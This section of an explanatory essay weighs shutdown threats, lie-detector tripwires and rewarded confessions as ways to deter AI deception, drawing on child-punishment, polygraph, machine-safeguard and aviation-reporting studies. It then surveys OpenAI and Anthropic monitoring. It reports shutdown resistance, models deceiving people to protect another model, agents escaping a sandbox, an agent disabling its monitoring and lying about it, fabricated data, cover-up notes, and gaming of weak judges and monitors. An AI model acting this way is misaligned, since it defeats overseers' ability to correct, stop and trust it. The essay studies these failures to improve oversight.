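Shutdown can deter a model from lying only if the model prefers to keep running, at least until it finishes its job. Theories of shutdown aversion predict that models with many different goals will have this preference. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this prediction in 2025. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine they ran on.

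According to Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over everything else.

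Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about what the user wanted. The user had asked them to solve all the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. The team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition and a stricter standard, under which any action other than accepting shutdown immediately counted as non-compliance:

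| Condition | Gemini accepted shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each when given the clarified instructions. A smaller replication, published by the training organisation BlueDot, tested o4-mini using Palisade's code and standard. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with an ordinary instruction to allow shutdown, and in none of another 100 with Google DeepMind's clearer wording. With only 100 runs, the true rate under the clearer wording could be as high as about 3%.

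The Palisade researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They too attribute the behaviour mostly to a drive to complete tasks. But they don't think ambiguous instructions fully explain it, because some models still resisted after very explicit instructions, and resistance increased when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's message instead of the user's. They also argue that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour doesn't explain why it occurs or when it will return.

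One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that a model might recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its goals and still obey because it gives explicit instructions more weight. Clear instructions would then change the model's behaviour but leave the motive in place. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, and that the experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one. The models may also not have treated the threat as real. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

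The two sides disagree more about survival drives than about tripwires. A drive to complete a task is enough to give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes. The threat of shutdown could therefore deter the agent from lying, but it could also give it a reason to hide a lie. Gemini fully accepted shutdown after finishing its task, which fits the payoff model's prediction that the threat is weakest at the end of a job.

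A drive to complete the task cannot easily explain every case. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment at two University of California campuses in which completing the task would have shut down another AI model. All seven models tested acted to protect the other model, sometimes by deceiving people, even though this meant defying their instructions.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for admitting misconduct instead of punishing it for being caught. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

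A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep the proceeds of the offence.

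Theories of self-reporting usually involve a smaller penalty for people who come forward. OpenAI's scheme eliminates the penalty and adds a reward. This removes the obstacle described earlier, where an agent stays silent because admitting a lie would cancel the lie's gains.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, invented facts and other misconduct. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved, so it is not the share of misconduct that went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

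Barak and colleagues also compared a somewhat improved version before and after training, which gives a better idea of what the training added. They had another model classify the confessions. When the tested model had behaved well, its confessions were already mostly accurate before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that its behaviour had broken an instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

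### Why a true admission may be easier than a false denial

Barak and colleagues argue that even if a model learns to deceive the judge that scores its answers, it usually won't deceive the one that scores its confessions, because telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating has the higher expected reward, but a model that cheats must then decide whether to admit it. If the judge of confessions is just as easy to fool, it believes half of all false denials, so a true admission earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. A true admission is easier to verify because the model can point to exactly what it did, and the judge only has to check that instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

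The model generally does better by admitting misconduct if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Unlike under a tripwire, the size of the gain from cheating doesn't matter, because the model keeps it whether or not it admits the misconduct.

OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak judge for both answers and confessions. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to get rule-breaking answers past the judge, and the judge became less accurate at spotting them. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

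This is good evidence for the argument, but the test favours it, because a miscounted sentence is easy to verify once the model has pointed it out, and the model had nothing to lose by doing so. An admission that the model secretly favours one company's products would be much harder to check. If the judge couldn't tell true admissions and denials from false ones, the reward would depend on whether it found admissions or denials more convincing. A judge too easily persuaded by admissions could teach the model to confess to things it hadn't done.

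OpenAI says the experiments were limited in scale and the published results are an early indication rather than definitive proof. Training might also have stopped before the model found a convincing false denial.

### What confessions miss

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't know that it had made a mistake. These are not lies, so they don't count against confessions as a way of detecting lies. But they still matter to the developer with the login page, because if the coding agent misread the test log, it will honestly report in its confession that all tests passed even though the page is broken.

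A model can also confess truthfully but leave out something important because the fixed format of the confession didn't ask about it. Barak and colleagues warn of this and say that the model's written reasoning may reveal such problems. In tests of how well a monitor could identify what had influenced a model's answer, monitors often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. The confession did help in some cases, and some of the tests concerned hints and biases that confessions are not designed to report, rather than misconduct.

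Confessions worked even when the model answered without written reasoning, so they might remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read. Asking for a confession separately also elicits information that an ordinary report may omit. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, a version of GPT-5 trained to confess was much more likely to admit misbehaviour than the standard model.

The most basic limitation of confessions is that they reveal misconduct without preventing it. A coding agent could claim that all tests pass, collect the reward for a successful repair, and then admit in its confession that two tests failed. The confession prevents harm only if the operator reads it before anyone acts on the false report.

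### When an admission has consequences

An operator might respond to lying with a tripwire that treats a confession as the best possible evidence of a lie and stops the agent immediately. That would change the agent's incentive to confess.

Suppose an accepted confession is worth 1 to the agent, the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, and a halt costs the agent S. The operator halts the agent if it admits a lie or if the judge rejects its denial. The expected payoffs are:

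- a true admission: 0.9 − S
- a false denial: 0.5 − 0.5S

Without a halt, admitting the fault is worth 0.4 more to the agent than denying it. With a halt, admitting is better only if S is below 0.8. A stronger judge that accepts only 10% of false denials raises this limit to 8. If the agent still has nine parts of a job to finish, each worth as much to it as the confession reward, then S is 9, and admitting is better only if the judge accepts fewer than 9% of false denials.

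A trained model may not make this comparison. If it learned to confess in training, where confessing had no consequences, it might keep confessing after an operator began to halt agents that did so. But it could stop if it were trained further on the results or learned what happens to agents that admit lying. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours models that either behave well or are dishonest about behaving badly.

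*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five models that had to report which factors had influenced their decisions. Changing how audits were distributed among the factors made the models more likely to report that a factor had played no part when it had. The paper treats this as evidence only of the effect's direction, but it shows that models' accounts of themselves can depend on how those accounts will be checked.

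In OpenAI's own follow-up, training improved confessions in most tests, but they seemed to get worse in one where the model had been warned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, and the model was threatened with a consequence for scoring high, not for confessing. Even so, an admission without the motive would leave out what an operator most needs to know.

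The operator can keep some of the benefit by responding more mildly to an admission than to a rejected denial. With the weaker judge, and a halt that counts as a loss of 9 for the agent, admitting is the better choice as long as its consequences are a loss of less than 4.9. Pausing the job while someone reruns the tests could meet this condition, provided the agent can then continue. OpenAI's experiments attached no such consequences to confessing, so they don't show whether a model would still be candid under this arrangement.

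## What punishment and false alarms do to people's honesty

*Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (University of Toronto, 2011) describes a study of three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools. Victoria Talwar of McGill University and Kang Lee of the University of Toronto studied how the children decided whether to admit a fault when doing so had consequences. The children lived in the same neighbourhood. Teachers at one school hit, slapped or pinched those who misbehaved, while teachers at the other used time-outs and verbal reprimands.

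An adult played a guessing game with each child, then told the child not to look at a hidden toy and briefly left the room. A camera recorded who peeked. When the adult came back and asked the children whether they had looked, 94% of the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with 54% from the other school, according to a summary by Carol Church of the University of Florida. Children from the punitive school also told more convincing lies and kept them up better under questioning.

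Talwar and Lee didn't assign the children to the schools and studied only one school of each kind, so some other difference between the schools could explain part of the gap. But the incentive to lie is clear. Trum, writing for a McGill magazine, explains that a child facing corporal punishment "might as well go for broke" and try lying. If adults punish the peeking itself, a confession brings certain punishment and a lie only risks it, as for the unaligned system in the shutdown game.

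The adult who asked the children about the toy was an experimenter, not their teacher. Talwar and Lee suggest that the children lied out of a learned fear of punishment, which they apparently brought to the experiment. If models generalise in a similar way, harsh penalties in one kind of training could make them less honest where there is no detector. The school study is a reason to test whether this happens in models, but it isn't evidence that it does.

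### Threats and appeals to honesty

Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison later varied the threat of punishment directly in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015). An adult told each of 372 children aged four to eight not to peek at a toy behind them, then left them alone with it for a minute. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* reports that 251 children peeked, and that 167 of those lied about it.

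The researchers told some of the children that they would be in trouble if they had peeked. They also told some that the truth would make the adult happy, and others that telling the truth was right and would make them happy with themselves. The Conversation gives approximate rates of lying for each combination:

| Appeal to honesty | Lied, no punishment expected | Lied, punishment expected |
|---|---|---|
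| None | over 80% | over 80% |
| The adult will be happy | 50% | 50% |
| It is the right thing to do | 40% | 80% |

If the six groups were about the same size, each had around 42 peekers, so the difference between 40% and 50% is about four children. The difference between 40% and 80% is much harder to attribute to chance. The threat seems to have cancelled the effect of the appeal to the children's own standards, but not that of the appeal to please the adult. Without any appeal, the threat had no visible effect, although so many children were already lying that the rate had little room to rise.

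Talwar concludes that "punishment does not promote truth-telling". The experiment supports this for a threat to punish peeking. It didn't test a threat to punish children who lied but not those who confessed, which is how a tripwire works. The result is therefore a better argument against penalising a coding agent for failed tests than against penalising it for lying about them.

Older children were more likely to lie and better at maintaining the lie. In another study that The Conversation cites, follow-up questions exposed around 80% of lying three- and four-year-olds but only 50% of those aged six and seven. In the AI Security Institute's tests, by contrast, detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But those models hadn't learned from earlier attempts to fool a detector, whereas children presumably learn from seeing which lies succeed.

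Punishment and deception may also reinforce each other. In a study of 302 families described by the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026), harsh punishment at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, and deception at eight predicted harsher punishment at nine. These are correlations, and something else, such as stress at home, could contribute to both the punishment and the deception. An operator who raises the penalty after every detected lie could start a similar cycle if heavier penalties lead the AI system to try harder to avoid detection.

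Rewarding the truth may be more dependable than threats or moral lessons. In a small 2020 experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, children reported their answers to maths problems under rules that favoured lying. A moral story and an instruction about honesty had temporary, inconsistent or no effects, but rewarding accurate reports made the children consistently more truthful. OpenAI's confessions also reward accurate reports, but a judge model has to decide which reports are accurate, which is harder than marking arithmetic.

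### Screening for spies with a polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy has used it to screen laboratory staff for spying, although hardly any of them are likely to be spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90 for an AI lie detector. The results depend on the threshold:

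| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failed tests that are right | 0.5% | 5% |

At the sensitive threshold, the test wrongly flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The strict threshold reduces this to about 20 but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

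Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and accuses 1,559 more loyal employees. By the rule used earlier for tripwires, this is worthwhile if a missed spy does at least 260 times as much harm as a false accusation, and some spies might do that much. The Council nevertheless considered the choice between the two thresholds unacceptable and judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Agencies kept using it, and *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a current Pentagon project to modernise it.

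Real screening is probably less accurate than the example. The National Research Council reports a median accuracy index of 0.86 in the laboratory data, but most of those tests concerned a specific incident, such as a mock crime. An employee knows whether they took a file home yesterday, but may not know whether something they once told a colleague counts as revealing classified information. A coding agent's claims about test results differ from its claims about its own aims in much the same way.

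False alarms also affect some honest people more than others. The Council cites evidence that truthful people may show the reactions expected of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. It warns that agencies can lose skilled employees because a failed test puts them under suspicion or because they fear that it will. In the payoff model, false alarms give an honest agent a reason to say less or nothing.

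Even so, the Council thought that screening probably deterred some violations and led some people to admit theirs, though the evidence was indirect. This benefit comes from people's belief in the polygraph, which can be much stronger than its accuracy justifies. The same belief is dangerous in managers, who may relax other security measures as a result. Screening may also do little to deter the most serious offenders, who have the strongest incentive and the most resources to defeat the test.

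Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but when the disease is rare they usually have a more accurate test to follow up a positive result. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the Council advised agencies to investigate after a failed result but never to use it as grounds for action against the employee. For a coding agent, that advice matters most when the detector flags a statement about the agent's aims, because rerunning the code's tests can't show whether the statement is true.

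### Safeguards that people switch off

Machine operators sometimes bypass guards that they find a nuisance, even though the operator is often the person the guard protects.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, surveyed 940 people connected with metalworking companies, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. Respondents estimated that almost 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily disabled. This is an opinion rather than a count, and the companies' own safety specialists put the figure at just under a third.

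The team also collected details of 202 cases in which an inspector found a disabled safeguard or an employee pointed one out. According to the full report, available from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, disabling a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. Operators mainly wanted to work faster or to see what the machine was doing, and companies tolerated the practice in almost 60% of cases. Accidents or near misses had occurred on about a fifth of the machines, although the disabled safeguard wasn't always the cause.

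Few of these stops were false alarms, strictly speaking, since a guard that halts a machine when someone opens it is working as intended. But an operator who has to watch the tool while adjusting it sees the halt as a pointless interruption. For 30% to 40% of the machines whose safeguards people had bypassed for set-up or automatic operation, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard in place.

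Operators also rated the practice much less dangerous than the inspectors did, averaging 2.53 on a six-point scale compared with the inspectors' 4.23. The report attributes this to experience, because people who have seen nothing go wrong a thousand times conclude that nothing ever will. Someone who has restarted a coding agent after 99 false trips may likewise restart it after the hundredth trip without reading that trip's report.

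When operators had disabled a safeguard for a particular task, they left it off during automatic operation in 69% of cases. Someone who switches off a lie detector to finish a database migration could just as easily forget to switch it back on.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, suggests that the problem has persisted. Respondents estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines across all industries, and on 39.6% in wood and metal companies. The earlier study asked about devices instead of machines, so the figures don't establish a trend. About 45% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said this of light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. An estimated 33% of machines were affected where managers tolerated the practice, compared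 with 22.9% where they didn't.

These findings apply fairly directly to AI tripwires, because people operate those too. Staff are more likely to leave a tripwire on if it pauses the agent for a quick check than if it discards an hour's work. If certain tasks often cause false trips, the company could approve a way to do them under closer supervision, so that staff don't have to disable the tripwire to get them done.

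### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has invited pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the reports go to NASA, which removes anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA doesn't ask who they are or use the reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern crimes or accidents.

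Reporting also protects a pilot if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
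- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no anonymity, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

A pilot who accidentally enters restricted airspace therefore gains by reporting it promptly, whereas a child at the punitive school could only lose by confessing. The first condition also prevents pilots from using the strategy described earlier, breaking a rule on purpose and then escaping the penalty by reporting it.

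The same condition excludes lies from the scheme's immunity, because lies are deliberate by definition. An equivalent scheme for the coding agent would grant it immunity for failed tests or an accidental deletion if it reported them promptly, and penalise it for lying about them. This would remove much of the motive for lying. But the operator would have to distinguish mistakes from deliberate misconduct, which researchers often struggle to do with language models.

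It isn't clear how much the immunity has increased reporting. Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* says the scheme receives tens of thousands of reports a year, and the pilots' association AOPA says pilots often file them to qualify for the waiver. This suggests that immunity matters to pilots, but neither fact shows how many reports they would file without it. The scheme also offers confidentiality and an independent recipient, and the effect of immunity can't be separated from theirs using the volume of reports alone. The FAA chose NASA to receive the reports because it expected anonymity to bring in more information.

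### Where models differ from people

A child who lies to avoid a slap is afraid of being hurt. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade a detector without fear or any other motive, so we can learn little from the evidence on children about how strongly a model would react to a penalty. The incentives are more similar, since a child and a reward-trained model both stand to gain from a lie that might avoid an otherwise certain penalty.

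A detector's reputation also matters less in training than it does among people. The polygraph can deter employees who trust it even if it would miss most of their lies, but a model in training loses reward only when the detector flags something. The strict threshold in the Council's example catches 20% of spies. If lies were caught at that rate under the rewards from the DolusChat experiments, a lie would earn 1.4 on average and the truth 1, so training would favour lying whatever the detector's reputation. Reputation could still influence a deployed model that has read about the detector, as the notice of a reviewer may have done in Ghosh's experiment.

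People who are punished also remember it, and so do others. A false accusation can follow an employee for years, and a pilot's earlier violation rules out immunity for five years. A coding agent without persistent memory, however, carries no memory of setting off a lie detector into its next session.

Developers can also run a more controlled experiment than Talwar and Lee could, by training copies of one model under different rules and counting how often each copy lies. Some copies would be penalised for failed work, some for lying about it, and the rest for both. The FAR.AI studies varied how many lies the detector caught, but not whether the assistant was penalised for the fault it was hiding.

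## How AI developers respond to detected deception in practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, but they weren't running on those tests. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that comes close to a large-scale tripwire, although it responds mainly to security breaches rather than lies.

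### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the system uses activation probes to score every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces. If a probe flags something suspicious, the case goes to automated reviewers that use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before human responders: the probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

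Probes that run on every token need later layers to filter out their false flags. Suppose the coding agent writes 10,000 tokens in an honest session and the probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000. If these errors are independent, 63% of honest sessions will contain at least one flag. But each extra layer can also dismiss a real case. If each of the four layers passes on 90% of the real cases it receives, and their errors are independent, only 66% reach a person. The stronger reviewers can't recover cases the probes miss, because those cases never reach them.

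OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause, which would give the coding agent plenty of time to delete the old password column.

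OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a model that may have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies considerably between tasks.

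### Which parts are fail-safe

The 30-minute rule is partly fail-safe because staff must stop the activity unless they can establish that nothing is wrong. But the stop still depends on people, so the agent keeps working if nobody answers the page. A fully fail-safe system would halt the agent in that case, and also if its monitor crashed. OpenAI's August accounts don't describe a mechanism for halting an agent after a monitor crash.

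OpenAI's eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. This would remove the delay and the dependence on staff, but also the person who can recognise a false alarm. The company's earlier alert figures give little indication of how often that person would be needed. According to LLMBase, a website that covered OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents in March 2026, about 1,000 conversations had set off moderate alerts that required human review, and none had reached the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from exercises in which staff deliberately provoked misconduct, so the total isn't a count of false alarms or of genuine incidents. With no alerts at the highest level, nobody could calculate the false alarm rate there.

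Outside companies that build products on OpenAI's models already face a stricter version of the rule. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these developers, explains that a conversation stopped by the monitoring generally can't be resumed. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so the agent may complete an action before it is stopped, and stopping doesn't undo the action. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. This is sensible after a real breach, but after a false alarm the customer still loses the conversation and has to check the work, and burdens like these lead factory staff to disable safeguards.

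In November, OpenAI introduced a further tool called Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

### How the system treats lies

OpenAI's automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, but lying isn't on the list. If the coding agent falsely reported that all tests pass, it would not cross a security boundary, so the false report alone wouldn't trigger the 30-minute rule. A lie is more relevant to the system if it helps an agent escape oversight.

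One such lie became public in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent moving a program to a new setup removed its connection to the monitoring system, then told the user that it hadn't. The agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard but took a routine coding instruction as permission to remove it. OpenAI suggests that this may be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but admits that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. Persistence could explain the removal, but it explains the denial less well, unless the agent had lost track of what it had done. A detector could have caught the false denial by comparing it with the changed code, without any information about the agent's motives.

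OpenAI deals with most dishonesty through training and uses pauses mainly for security breaches. It is training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions, abilities and limitations, and improving the reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour in them. The danger of teaching models to evade detection therefore comes more from its training than from its pause rule.

OpenAI is also reducing the motive to lie, with new graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Ozer and Nti similarly made it acceptable for their agents to report a faulty test. The July incident shows why this matters. The security test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

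### Keeping detection out of the reward

OpenAI's main precaution against teaching models to evade detection is to avoid grading their written reasoning during reinforcement learning, since its 2025 experiment showed that a model penalised for that reasoning could keep cheating without the monitor detecting it. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, OpenAI admitted that it had broken one of its safety rules for months while training at least seven released GPT-5 models, and had discovered this only after someone built a bot to look for violations. The rule appears to be the one against grading reasoning. The episode shows that a developer needs to check its training pipeline as well as its models, though it doesn't prove that any of these models learned to hide its intentions.

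Detections can also affect how researchers train later models. After the July incident, OpenAI designed new training against the kinds of misconduct its investigation had found. This training could teach the models to behave better, or only to avoid the forms of misconduct that the monitors recognise.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the system would do on an unfamiliar incident, because researchers had used hindsight from the investigation to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

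In a smaller test with the same weakness, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which an internal model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and reviewers judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is good evidence of improvement on known problems, but the simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic also listed in the October account are better suited to finding new ones.

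### The September misalignment reports

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misconduct by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for disclosing such cases. At least two of the six involve dishonesty. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one case in which models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol set out to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source, and another in which a model fabricated a company's earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. It also mentions models that left instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating.

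Most of the other cases involve agents that uploaded files or exchanged messages without permission. Those agents broke rules, but they didn't necessarily lie.

The dishonest cases are more like the coding agent's false report than a plot against OpenAI. A model couldn't do what the task required and hid that. A lie detector might catch an invented earnings figure but miss a mistake that the model doesn't mention.

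The reports show that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is, because they include only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. Disclosure can also take months. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, and OpenAI disclosed it about eleven months later.

### Withholding a whole model

OpenAI has slowed or stopped work on whole models over both their possible capabilities and their behaviour. In August 2026, it slowed the development of Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a policy tripwire, triggered by what the model might be able to do. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short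 of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

Shelving a model protects the public from its lies, but the model learns nothing from being shelved. The people who build its successor do learn from it, and they know roughly which tests the successor has to pass. If the successor does better on those tests, it may be more honest, or its developers may have unintentionally fitted it to the tests.

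Suppose a developer can produce many candidate successors, 30% of them honest, and its usual test passes 90% of honest candidates and 20% of dishonest ones. The developer then revises its training in response to the failures. In one scenario, the revisions only help dishonest candidates pass, raising their pass rate from 20% to 60%. In the other, the dishonest pass rate rises by the same amount, but the revisions also double the share of honest candidates from 30% to 60%. A fresh test, which had no influence on the revisions, still has the original pass rates.

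| | Before revisions | Better at passing only | Better at passing and more honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that are honest | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Candidates that pass the usual test | 41% | 69% | 78% |
| Honest share of those that pass | 66% | 39% | 69% |
| Candidates that pass the fresh test | 41% | 41% | 62% |

Results on the usual test improve sharply in both scenarios, even though in the first, a model that passes is much less likely to be honest than one that passed before. The fresh test distinguishes the two scenarios because its pass rate rises only if the candidates have become more honest. A developer could therefore publish a successor's results on tests it had withheld from everyone who worked on the revisions.

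A fresh test would still mislead if models recognised it as a test and behaved better as a result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and supplements its fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and audits that try to provoke failures. For checkable claims, the most direct evidence of honesty would come from ordinary work. If GPT-6.2 Astra's successor as a coding agent wrote fewer false reports in real sessions, and reruns of the tests confirmed this, its developers would have good reason to think it was more honest about its work.

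### Anthropic's practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses AI to monitor AI, but it has put less emphasis on automatic shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people. Stalling an action is milder than ending a session and, unlike a later review, can prevent harm.

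In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that this monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times each. If the 50% comes from the same test, it must count an attack as caught when the monitor flagged it at least once in ten runs. The average detection rate in a single run was between 23% and 47%. This range is more relevant than the 50% because a tripwire usually gets only one attempt. The attacks were specially designed simulations of sabotage, though, so the rate for ordinary false reports could be quite different.

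METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards handed some requests over to a weaker model. The user still got an answer, so a false alarm was less disruptive than a refusal or a halt would have been. These safeguards respond to what a user asks rather than to whether Fable has lied, so they give Fable no particular reason to be honest or to hide a lie.

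### The developer's reasons not to look

A developer that finds deception may have to delay a product, stop a training run or admit the problem in public. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the breach investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had taken a popular internal system offline for further testing, even though this slowed its own work.

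These decisions count against the simplest prediction, that a company will ignore problems that are expensive to address. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, in remarks that thezvi also quotes. But the pause followed an attack on another company, and Hugging Face had disclosed that attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The pause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI responds once an incident is public than of how hard it looks for problems that nobody else can see.

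Suppose a more thorough search would uncover deception and delay a release, costing the developer $100 million. If the deception goes unnoticed, it has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, or $500 million on average. The search is worthwhile for society, but a developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm would spend $100 million to save itself an average of $50 million.

A developer can weaken its monitoring without cancelling it, by raising the alert threshold, leaving some work unmonitored or dismissing alerts too readily. OpenAI's pause rule creates some pressure to dismiss alerts, because responders who conclude within 30 minutes that an alert is false avoid interrupting valuable work. People outside the affected team could counter this by re-examining a sample of the dismissed alerts.

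### Disclosure and outside checks

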